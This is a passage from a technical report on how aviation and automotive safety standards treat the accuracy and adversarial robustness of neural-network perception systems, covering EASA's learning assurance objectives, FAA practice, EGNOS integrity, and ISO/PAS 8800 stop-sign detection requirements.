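EGNOS fully meets ICAO's integrity requirement but not its continuity requirement, even in its core area. For a final approach of about 150 seconds, ICAO's figure allows an interruption in about one approach in 12,500. EGNOS commits to no more than one in 1,000 in the core area and one in 200 in most of Europe, excluding days with strong geomagnetic storms. The European Union nevertheless considers this sufficient for civil aviation. ICAO's guidance also lets authorities publish approaches that fall short on continuity if they add operational precautions, such as forbidding airlines to plan flights that depend on satellite navigation alone. EGNOS has no such exemption for integrity, where the limit is one undetected dangerous error in five million approaches.

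This is the clearest case in aviation of a regulator accepting guidance that is available less of the time in return for a stronger bound on error. EGNOS must still meet the accuracy requirement, and horizontally it does so by a wide margin. When the service stops, the pilot knows and can break off the approach or use other equipment.

A robust network that misreads more ordinary images involves a different trade-off, because its additional errors come without warning. The precedent would fit better if the network gave no answer on those images and signalled that it had not. Authorities could then treat these cases as a loss of availability and decide how much of it to accept based on the severity of an announced loss.

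ICAO has also made the opposite trade, accepting a looser worst-case bound in return for evidence of good ordinary performance. A vertical alert limit of 10 metres would require σ to be below 1.9 metres, while a limit of 35 metres allows up to 6.6 metres, so guidance is available much more often. To use a limit above 10 metres, a service has to show that the probability of a vertical error over 10 metres is below 10⁻⁷ per approach when everything is working, and that the probability of an error over 15 metres is below 10⁻⁵ when a satellite system has a fault.

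### Missed threats and false alerts

A system that warns of other aircraft or terrain can miss a real danger or warn when there is none. Making it more sensitive reduces the first error and increases the second. The FAA asks designers of failure warnings to maximise the detection of genuine failures and minimise false alerts. It does not specify how much of one to trade for the other, but the severity classes provide a basis for setting that ratio.

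*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with a network that finds other aircraft in camera images, first as an adviser to a pilot and then as part of an autonomous aircraft. The report came from a joint project between EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, and its classifications do not bind EASA in a real certification.

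| What goes wrong | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails and reports it, no other aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| The system fails and reports it, another aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| The system fails silently, no other aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| The system fails silently, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
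| Misleading alerts or detections | Major | Catastrophic |

For the system that advises the pilot, a silent failure while another aircraft approaches is one severity class worse than a misleading alert. On the FAA's scale for large aeroplanes, the designer could therefore accept about a hundred times as many misleading alerts as silent failures of this kind. An announced failure is two classes less severe than a silent one, so it could occur about 10,000 times as often.

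Below 300 feet, the designers preferred no warnings to frequent false ones, so the system suppresses its alerts. Otherwise, vehicles and parked aircraft would set it off while the crew is busy taking off or landing. Cima and colleagues class a failure of this suppression as major. If the system wrongly stays silent above 300 feet, they treat it as a silent failure.

These classes assume that pilots look out of the window as carefully as they would without the system. If pilots came to rely on it, a failure would need a more severe class. The autonomous aircraft has no pilot to judge an alert, and a false detection near the ground could make it pitch down. Missed and false detections are therefore both catastrophic, and a more sensitive detector would make fewer of the first but more of the second. The maker of an autonomous aircraft could not use the hundred-to-one ratio for piloted aircraft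 to justify a robust network that raises more false alarms.

### Protection levels without an error model

A perception network might be able to have its own protection level. Researchers have begun to calculate error bounds for vision-based landing, but protection levels in satellite navigation depend on knowledge that is hard to obtain for a network, and even harder to obtain when the network is under attack.

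One difficulty is that the navigation standards separate the signal from the device that interprets it. In the rules that CAAP (2023) adopted from ICAO, the requirements for satellite signals assume a fault-free receiver, one with no failures that affect integrity, continuity or availability. Other standards cover the receiver, which does well-understood arithmetic. In a vision-based system, the network takes the place of the receiver. Adversarial inputs exploit weaknesses in the network, so requirements that assumed a fault-free network would not cover the errors these inputs cause.

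The bound also needs a trustworthy σ. For satellite signals, engineers can estimate σ from long records of clock errors and atmospheric disturbances. Cima and colleagues explain that the available guarantees for a trained network concern its average error across all the conditions it was designed for, and hold only if the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images. An attacker would look for conditions in which the network does worse than this average.

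Combining many images does not remove an error that they all share. Aircraft systems commonly filter a series of measurements with methods that assume the errors have a mean of zero, a known spread and no correlation from one measurement to the next. Suppose a network's position estimates have a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 estimates reduces this to 1 metre, and the protection level, which is the calculated bound on the error, is 5.3 metres. If a pattern beside the runway shifts every estimate by 20 metres in the same direction, the scatter between estimates stays the same. The protection level is therefore still 5.3 metres although the average is wrong by about 20 metres, and a large error with a small bound is the most dangerous kind.

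Satellite navigation itself is not fully protected against deception. The European Union lists jamming, which drowns out the signal, and spoofing, which imitates it, among the causes of poor performance. It says the likely symptoms are lower accuracy or a complete loss of service, and that integrity is not compromised. That is plausible for jamming, because a receiver without a signal stops providing guidance, but much less convincing for successful spoofing, because the false signals could look healthy and lead the receiver to calculate a small protection level around a false position. The European Union leaves the detection and control of both to local authorities.

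A mathematical proof could supply part of what is missing. If a verifier proves that no perturbation within a threat model can shift the estimated position by more than 8 metres, those 8 metres can be added to the ordinary error bound without assuming how often attacks occur. The bound would have to be tight. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels in a runway corner's position can put a distant aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mainly along its path. The proof would not cover attacks outside the threat model, and nobody has the records needed to estimate how often those would happen.

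An authority could avoid estimating how often attacks occur by assuming that one is always under way. The FAA already does something similar for weather. If an aeroplane is designed to land in very poor visibility, the safety analysis usually assumes that it meets such conditions with a probability of 1. Making the same assumption about attacks would require a very robust network. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.7%, so nearly one picture in five lacks a correct answer that is proved to be stable, even for very faint changes to the picture. A system built on such a network would have to withhold its answer, or find it by other means, in a large share of cases before it could approach an integrity risk of one in five million.

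## Aviation rules for trained models

The FAA and EASA rely on development assurance to catch errors in software. This works as long as engineers can say what each part of a program is for. They cannot do that for a trained network, so both authorities have had to decide what other evidence to accept.

### Why ordinary software rules do not fit

Makers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that an international committee wrote and that both the FAA and EASA accept. Engineers break each system requirement into smaller ones until each one corresponds to particular lines of code. Testers then check each requirement and record which code their tests run. If no test reaches a line, either a test is missing or the line does something no requirement calls for.

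A requirement to warn the pilot when the aircraft is below 60 metres with its landing gear up becomes a line or two of code with a condition in it. The tester needs at least one case in which the warning sounds and one in which it stays silent. Compare the small network used earlier to explain proofs:

score = max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.12.

Any picture runs an image network's whole calculation, and no requirement explains why one of the network's millions of constants is, say, 0.12 and not 0.15.

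Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. An assessor therefore learns almost nothing from the coverage figure. All three work for manufacturers (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace) that would have to supply whatever evidence replaces it. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, described the same gap in 2021. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) states that the detailed design a machine develops cannot be traced directly to functional needs.

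The existing standard remains useful for the program that runs the network, and EASA expects applicants to keep using it there. They can use it to show that the aircraft's computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that training produced good weights.

### What learning assurance adds

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained model must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and be sufficiently robust and able to generalise to new data. Much of the method comes from two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and up again through the tests. In 2020 the first project, which used a camera-based landing aid as its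 example, added a second V for the learning and called the result a W. Cima and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Derive requirements for the network from those for the system.
2. Collect and label data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the performance metrics, the candidate designs and the training method.
4. Train the candidates and compare them on the validation data.
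5. Measure the chosen model on the test data, and pass its performance and failures to the safety assessment.
6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Verify that the converted model has kept the required properties.
8. Check independently that the company handled the data and the training properly.

The separation between validation and test data limits how a company can trade accuracy for robustness. Suppose it trains a runway detector with five settings of β, the weight that TRADES places on robustness. It may compare all five on the validation data. If it instead chooses the one that scores best on the test data, that score may be partly luck and is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new images. EASA also warns that retraining after the final test may invalidate the test data and require a new set. For a landing system, that could mean more flights over more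 runways. If the company discovers a weakness to adversarial inputs only at this stage, fixing it may therefore require new test data as well as reduce accuracy.

EASA turned these ideas into numbered objectives in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular aircraft through a project document called a Certification Review Item. Each objective comes with "anticipated" means of compliance, EASA's suggestions for how an applicant might meet it.

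### The objectives for accuracy, stability and robustness

| Objective | Task for the applicant | Evidence that EASA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| LM-07 | Weigh bias against variance when choosing a family of models, and show that training is reproducible | Estimates from validation data or repeated sampling |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance | Results on the test data, passed to the safety assessment |
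| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability throughout its ODD | Tests with expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Tests with snow or fog, with data unlike the training data, and with "adversarial" cases |
| LM-14 | Verify the predicted generalisation bounds | Results on the test data |
| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the version that runs on the aircraft | As for LM-12 |
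| IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of that version | Tests with snow or fog and with data unlike the training data |

None of these objectives sets a pass mark. The applicant uses the safety assessment to define the metrics and required values, and EASA decides whether to accept them.

Stability under LM-12 can differ greatly from the property that certified accuracy measures. EASA's example of a fluctuation is sensor noise, which is random. Such noise does far less harm than a perturbation of the same size chosen to cause an error, so a network could pass any reasonable number of noise tests and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

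LM-13 comes closer to addressing attackers. EASA defines its "adversarial" test cases as cases that do not derive from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. The definition doesn't mention an attacker or a limit on the change, so a smear on the lens would qualify as well as a computed perturbation. It has the advantage of not depending on anyone's intentions, but it leaves the threat model unspecified. The CIFAR-10 results showed that the choice between a limit of 2/255 and one of 8/255 can change nominal accuracy by ten points.

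EASA suggests finding such cases with an optimisation program that searches, as an adversary would, for inputs that make the model fail. The applicant can then add these inputs to the training data and retrain. This resembles adversarial training but may be much weaker, because a fixed collection contains only inputs that fooled an earlier version of the network. In the driving study that retrained a three-dimensional detector on a fixed set of perturbed images, an adversarial object made for the original detector still fooled the retrained one. The applicant would need to attack the retrained model again before claiming an improvement.

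EASA considers formal methods, its term for mathematical proof techniques, a promising means of meeting LM-13 but adds that they appear limited to local evaluations. That was a fair judgement in 2024. The 2026 study of a runway classifier on shrunken images supports it, since the verifier could certify only 16% of sampled images for camera movements of 10 centimetres. The stability objective, however, covers the whole ODD, and the applicant must confirm under LM-16 that the evidence does too before closing the verification. Local proofs cannot cover the whole ODD, so in practice most of the evidence has to come from tests.

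EASA asks for less when evaluating performance, where the tests should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose engineers divide each of the six geometric parameters of a landing system into ten ranges. The ranges form a million full combinations but only 1,500 pairs. Each image covers 15 pairs, so a few hundred well-chosen images could cover every pair. This is a sensible way to look for ordinary errors, but it offers little protection against someone searching for the one combination of angle, distance and ground pattern that makes the network fail.

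### Bounds on generalisation

LM-14 concerns the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Before training, under LM-04, the applicant should state a bound on this gap and the confidence with which it holds. One of the formulas EASA gives is

gap < √( [ D · ln(2N/D) + ln(1/δ) ] / N ).

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. D, the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of a family of models as the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

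With a D of one million, which is modest for image networks, and ten million training images, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points, which is useless for a safety assessment. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA also concluded from its first project with Daedalean that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

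In the meantime, EASA points to bounds that engineers can calculate from test results regardless of the model's complexity. If a network makes no errors on 300,000 independent test images, its error rate on similar images is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. This method requires a large test set in addition to the training set. Both kinds of bound cover only average error, so a network could meet a tight bound under LM-14 and still have no robustness to adversarial inputs.

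EASA left part of the practical detail to a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), and expects to draw on it when refining the means of compliance for LM-13, LM-14 and IMP-10. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described the project's subjects, including methods and tools for generalisation, representative data and robustness, as central to making AI assurance practicable. Until EASA turns that work into accepted methods, each applicant has to negotiate how much robustness testing is enough.

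### From the trained model to the aircraft

A model usually changes between the training computer and the aircraft. Engineers may store its numbers with fewer digits or rearrange its calculations so they run faster. EASA therefore asks for the stability and robustness checks to be repeated under IMP-09 and IMP-10, but its suggested evidence for IMP-10 leaves out the adversarial cases.

The omission may matter less than it seems, because under IMP-06 the applicant lists the properties the model must keep and verifies that the conversion has not harmed them. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. Elsewhere it also suggests analysing the implementation, or checking that the same test data give the same results. The applicant has to show that robustness to a stated perturbation survives the conversion if the list includes it. If the list covers only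 accuracy, a proof of the trained model's robustness may not apply to the converted version used in flight.

The two-input network's lowest score under changes of up to 0.1 was 0.02, just above the zero that separates "sign" from "no sign". If the onboard version rounded the constant 0.12 to 0.1, that score would drop to zero and the proof would fail. The network would still give the same answer for the unaltered picture, so an ordinary accuracy test might show no difference.

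### What the guidance permits on lower accuracy

EASA's suggestions for LM-07 contain the most direct statement on accepting a less accurate model. Statistical bias is error that remains because a family of models is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the result depends on the particular training data. Applicants usually select the model with the lowest error on the validation data, since it tends to balance bias and variance best. But they may select a simpler model with higher bias "as long as performance metrics including accuracy are met". EASA explains that simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and may generalise better.

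Robustness isn't among these reasons, and robust networks tend to be larger than ordinary ones, not simpler, so an applicant could not use the sentence as written to justify a robust network. The reasoning behind it would still apply to robustness, though. EASA lets an applicant choose a model for some other merit once it meets its performance requirements, and none of the objectives from LM-05 to LM-16 excludes robustness as that merit.

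The rules give no matching permission to a model that misses its accuracy requirement, so network B from the opening example would pass or fail as it did under a rule with a plain minimum. Unlike that rule, learning assurance lets the applicant add a second requirement, such as a certified accuracy of at least 50% for a stated threat model. Under LM-10, the applicant verifies the model against its requirements. With the added requirement, network B would pass this verification with a certified accuracy of 60%, while network A, though more accurate, would fail because it has no certified accuracy.

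An applicant has little reason to volunteer such a requirement, which would add work and might reduce accuracy. EASA could press for one through a Certification Review Item. It probably would not do so for an advisory system, because its guidance presents adversarial cases as one suggestion among several.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA writes, "Introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations." This expectation concerns the safety of the function and doesn't forbid every loss of accuracy. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how the applicant verified the model's generalisation, robustness and "appropriate" level of performance. A landing system with a less accurate network could still be as safe as before if the rest of the system handled the additional errors. The statement does rule out relaxing the limit on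 hazardous failures on the grounds that networks have difficulty meeting it.

### Which assurance levels are open

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only in functions of limited criticality. The components must contain no items at assurance levels A or B, the two most demanding, and must have been trained on labelled data before installation. An applicant cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

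This excludes some of the functions that would benefit most from a worst-case guarantee. Cima and colleagues classify a silent failure to detect an aircraft on a collision course as hazardous, even if the system only advises the pilot, and a hazardous failure normally requires level B. They classify a misleading alert from the same system as major, which corresponds to level C. EASA would not yet consider a network for that role, however accurate or robust it was, unless the design of the whole system limited the failures the network could cause.

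### Proposals and standards still in draft

EASA meant Issue 02 as a basis for formal rules, and on 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal for them, a draft for public comment called Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the NPA covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data. EASA expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology, so they would be unlikely to include a figure such as a minimum robust accuracy at 8/255.

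Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet issued its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 but also not yet issued in September, is to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. It may matter more to aircraft makers than the first, since the evidence needed for a landing system will depend on how EASA fits the general requirements into the airworthiness rules.

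EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. According to EASA (2026), this is the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Perception errors are more serious at Level 3 because there may be no pilot on board to see an aircraft that the system misses.

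Industry is meanwhile writing a standard that could do for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, comes from the same SAE and EUROCAE committee that described the problem in 2021. As of August 2025, the draft of its first issue covered only models that were trained on labelled data and did not change in service, and only up to level C. The committee has not yet agreed on levels A and B.

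In their presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On that view, a model has to reach its threshold but gains nothing from exceeding it, which would suit a maker who wants to give up surplus accuracy. The draft does not cover information security, so a maker would need other guidance on deliberate attacks. The committee is preparing a separate report on security.

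The standard is late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's public page for WG-114, the European half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA was already concerned that the standard might come too late to support its rulemaking.

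### The FAA's case-by-case approach

EASA began with general objectives and is now applying them to products, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and write general guidance later. Under the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, applicants are to use existing certification methods except where these are clearly inadequate. If a new method is needed, the applicant and the FAA agree on it in an issue paper, which records how the project will show compliance. The FAA wants to begin with narrow, low-criticality functions, such as advice to pilots at level D, and with models that do not keep learning in service.

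The FAA also has a substantive objection to the draft standard. It considers that ED-324 places too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that the process delivers. In meetings with industry, it has named six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones in the data
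- behaviour, both inside the ODD and outside it
- expected error in use
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes
- completeness of the data

Sensitivity comes closest to adversarial robustness. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant has a limit on its sensitivity that holds for every input, and its maker could offer that limit as evidence about the delivered product. A proof might fit more naturally into the FAA's scheme than into a list of development activities. But the definition does not specify whether sensitivity means the average change or the worst one. If an applicant is allowed to measure it with random noise, the result has the same weakness as a noise test under LM-12.

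Precision and expected error are also on the list, and the FAA has published no rule for trading one characteristic for another. An applicant sets a requirement for each and has to meet them all. As with EASA, an applicant can choose a less accurate network only if it still meets the accuracy requirement.

A manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic needs both authorities to accept the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to prepare for the stricter of the two authorities' requirements until the rules converge. Following this advice only adds cost for most paperwork, but it could be impossible for accuracy and robustness if one authority set a high minimum for average performance, the other set a high minimum for worst-case performance, and no available network met both.

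### What the authorities have accepted so far

The best-documented American case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose the function as a trial because a poor recommendation does little harm and the pilot always decides. For the same reasons, the function is at level D. The company submitted a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and method, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can comply and applies to several of the agency's standards for aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax the normal requirements for level D.

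This is a useful precedent for learning assurance but a weak one for perception. For any flight condition, Collins can presumably compare the network's answer with a correct one from the older algorithm. The maker of a runway detector has no such reference and depends on people to label its images. An outsider near the airport is also unlikely to tamper with the inputs to an altitude recommendation.

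In Europe, several manufacturers had applied under the concept paper's objectives by 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named systems that warn of a runway overrun as the likely first candidates, followed by traffic detection. Ryan's account of EASA's AI conference in September 2026 describes draft rules and demonstrations but no approved system. One of the ten finalists in the conference's competition helps crews compare options in the cockpit, and its maker stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions.

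## How car safety standards turn risk into detection requirements

Aviation authorities publish the probability of failure they will accept for each severity class, but the main car safety standards leave most such figures to the manufacturer. These standards describe how to derive testable numbers from road accidents, ending with the requirements for a perception network.

### Faults, insufficiencies and AI elements

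ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers faults such as a broken chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be (0 to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event would be dangerous (0 to 4), and how hard the harm would be for the driver or others to avoid (0 to 3). If no rating is zero, their sum determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL): 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. For example, a software fault that makes a self-driving car ignore stop signs could kill people (3), would matter on many trips (4), and would happen with nobody able to intervene (3), so the level is D. If an attentive driver could almost always brake in time, the last rating would be 1 and the level would be B.

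A higher ASIL demands more rigorous development, much as a higher DAL does in aviation. ISO 26262 also sets a target for random hardware failures, fewer than one in 100 million hours at level D, but it has no target for how often a network may misread an image. *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, from the safety company UL, explains that the standard covers only malfunctions. A network that fails to detect a faded sign has not malfunctioned in this sense, because the computer carried out the calculation as designed.

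ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. A triggering condition is what causes such a limit to take effect. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstances that led to the mistake. ISO lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of such behaviour, and considers these causes particularly relevant to machine learning. A network that fails when dirt covers part of a sign fits the definition of a functional insufficiency well. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so the same failure is harder to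 classify if someone caused it on purpose.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. ISO explains in the introduction that it could not set detailed requirements for products or processes because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Manufacturers instead construct an assurance argument for each project, in effect a safety case for the AI elements in that vehicle. According to ISO's summary of its scope, the specification also does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It is therefore unlikely to set a minimum accuracy or a perturbation size that every network must withstand.

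### From accident rates to a validation target

ISO 21448 separates the level of risk a manufacturer may accept from the evidence that the vehicle meets it. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk, for example an accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. The validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the vehicle meets this criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length.

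Suppose the criterion is at most one dangerous, needless emergency stop per million kilometres. If such stops occur at random, a fleet has to drive about three million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets this criterion. A criterion ten times as strict would need ten times the distance, which is one reason manufacturers also use simulation and test tracks.

Ordinary driving reveals little about altered signs, no matter how many miles are driven. ISO 21448 partly allows for this by treating known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. A manufacturer can test known scenarios directly. Once researchers have published a sticker attack, for example, the manufacturer's engineers can print the sticker and drive past it. For unknown scenarios, which include attacks nobody has devised yet, the manufacturer has to estimate the remaining risk.

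Acceptance criteria can also allow some false alarms. An annex to the 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives an example of how to define and validate an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking. As with aviation's traffic warnings, reducing false alarms tends to increase missed dangers.

### A stop sign, from the road to the network

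*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, is the most detailed public example of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a perception network. In the example, an automated vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to find traffic signs. Other software combines the detections with other information and decides what to do.

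The requirements become more technical at each step:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Single sign | A permitted probability of missing it, given how many signs the vehicle meets |
| Single frame, sign present | Correct detection in 95% of frames when a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres |
| Single frame, no sign present | No false detection in more than 99% of frames |
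| Position | Within 1.2 metres of the sign's true position |
| Network | Mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs |

Hawkins leaves the first two values open. In a real project they would come from a safety analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The false-detection limit is worded ambiguously, as "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The table uses what seems the most likely meaning, that false detections may occur in fewer than 1% of frames. The limit could also mean that the network must not report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence.

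To convert a requirement per sign into a requirement per frame, engineers need to know the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision software requires, the vehicle's top speed and how hard it can brake on a poor road. Suppose the camera takes ten frames per second and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, the car needs about 22 metres to stop, so the camera takes about 43 frames between 80 metres from the sign and the point where the car must start braking. At 50 mph, the car needs about 62 metres to stop, which leaves only eight frames.

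False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. A sign's position also matters, because the sign may apply only to another lane, such as a motorway exit.

### Ninety-five percent of frames and a precision of 0.90

Average precision, measured here from 0 to 1, combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. Hawkins treats it as a weighted assessment of all three frame-level requirements, and explains that a suitable minimum score represents an acceptable trade-off between them. Engineers therefore don't have to optimise each kind of error separately. A network that misses slightly more signs can still pass if it makes fewer false detections.

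A detector can also pass on a combined score but fail the frame-level requirement. If it finds 90% of the stop signs in a test set, places every box correctly and never reports a sign that isn't there, its average precision is 0.90, which meets the requirement for the network. But if every sign in the test set is within 80 metres, it misses twice as many as the frame-level requirement allows. Hawkins does require engineers to justify the threshold, for instance by calculating distances from the video images to connect errors in the boxes with errors in metres. An assessor should examine that justification closely, because the 0.90 threshold determines how much accuracy a manufacturer may give up.

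### The conditions a network has to withstand

The network must reach the same mAP under a range of conditions:

| Feature | Values in the example |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Adversarial inputs are not on the list. Obscuration and damage come closest, since a sticker both hides part of a sign and alters its appearance. But passing the obscuration test is only weak evidence of robustness to stickers, because branches and dirt, like random noise, are not chosen to mislead the network. A network that can read half-hidden signs may still misread a sign when an attacker's sticker covers far less than half of it.

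The list is an example that a manufacturer could extend, but even this version takes a lot of data to cover. Its values form 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires samples of every viable one. The project starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 classes of sign. If most combinations can occur, that is too few for one image of each class in each combination. Engineers fill some of the gaps with synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Adding sticker types and positions to the list would multiply the combinations again.

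People who did not help develop the network assemble a separate set of images for the final verification. The set includes extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for people or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Engineers also test fog separately because it is especially difficult for the vehicle's camera. They gradually add artificial haze to the images until the network no longer meets its requirement, using a method called DeepCert that provides evidence from both tests and formal verification. The selected network maintains an mAP of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

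In the simple haze model described earlier, white haze at a level of 0.5 would shift a black pixel by about 127 steps on the 255-step scale, but a network that tolerates this haze may still fail on much smaller adversarial changes. A network that passes the haze test may also fail to recognize some signs at that haze level, because mAP is an average over many images.

The fog test is meant to show that the network spots stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins does not report how well people perform in the same haze, so the comparison depends on the choice of 0.90. The same benchmark would be very demanding for adversarial stickers, because people can usually read the altered signs and a network that missed one would do worse than a competent driver.

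### When all the frames fail together

Hawkins does not show how the 95%-of-frames requirement follows from a permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles. The relationship between the two depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent.

Suppose the safety analysis allows one missed stop sign per million miles, and the car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles. It passes 200,000 signs in a million miles, so it may miss any one of them with a probability of 5 in a million. Suppose also that the decision software overlooks a sign only if the network misses it in the last five frames before the braking point. If each frame failed independently with a probability of 5%, the probability of five misses in a row would be

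0.05⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 3 in 10 million. That is 16 times better than required, and the 95% requirement would look generous.

Frames of the same sign are rarely independent, because the same dirt, light or sticker appears in all of them. Over 10,000 approaches to stop signs with 40 frames each, a network that misses two frames on every approach detects the sign in 95% of frames, and so does a network that misses all 40 frames on 500 approaches and none on the others. Both meet the frame-level requirement, but the first will almost always give the car enough detections to stop, while the second makes it run one stop sign in twenty.

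Now suppose that one sign in 10,000 carries a patch that hides it in every frame, while errors on all other signs remain independent. The share of missed frames rises only from 5% to 5.01%, a difference that few tests would detect. But the probability of missing the last five frames rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is 320 times the earlier figure and 20 times the permitted one. The car fails every time at the patched sign, and an attacker can choose a busy junction where many cars with the same network will pass. The share of missed frames therefore no longer bounds the risk.

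The same problem affects false detections. A camera that takes ten frames per second records 36,000 frames an hour, so a limit of 1% allows about 360 false detections in that time. If they are scattered, the decision software can discard them. But a roadside picture that the network takes for a stop sign in 40 successive frames could stop the car, even though those frames are only 0.11% of the hour's total.

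Engineers can address part of this within Hawkins's scheme. Testing each level of fog separately shows whether failures are concentrated in fog, which an average over all weather would hide. They could also set a requirement for whole approaches, such as a limit on how often the network misses five frames in a row before the braking point. To cover attacks, the test approaches would have to include signs with patches optimised against the network. Ruling out five misses in a row on a given approach would require a proof that the network detects the sign in at least one of the five frames, whatever a patch of a given size contains.

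### Choosing a less accurate network

Car safety standards, like those in aviation, only require a network to meet a minimum, so manufacturers have considerable room to give up surplus average accuracy for robustness.

The way Hawkins selects the final network could prevent this, however. Engineers train many candidates and keep those that meet the requirements for performance and robustness to the listed conditions. They then choose a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other candidate is better on one criterion without being worse on another. The criteria are missed signs and false detections, and the engineers weigh what each error would do to the vehicle's behaviour. With three invented candidates, the choice might look like this:

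| Candidate | Frames with a missed sign | Frames with a false detection | Certified accuracy against a small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.9% | 50% |

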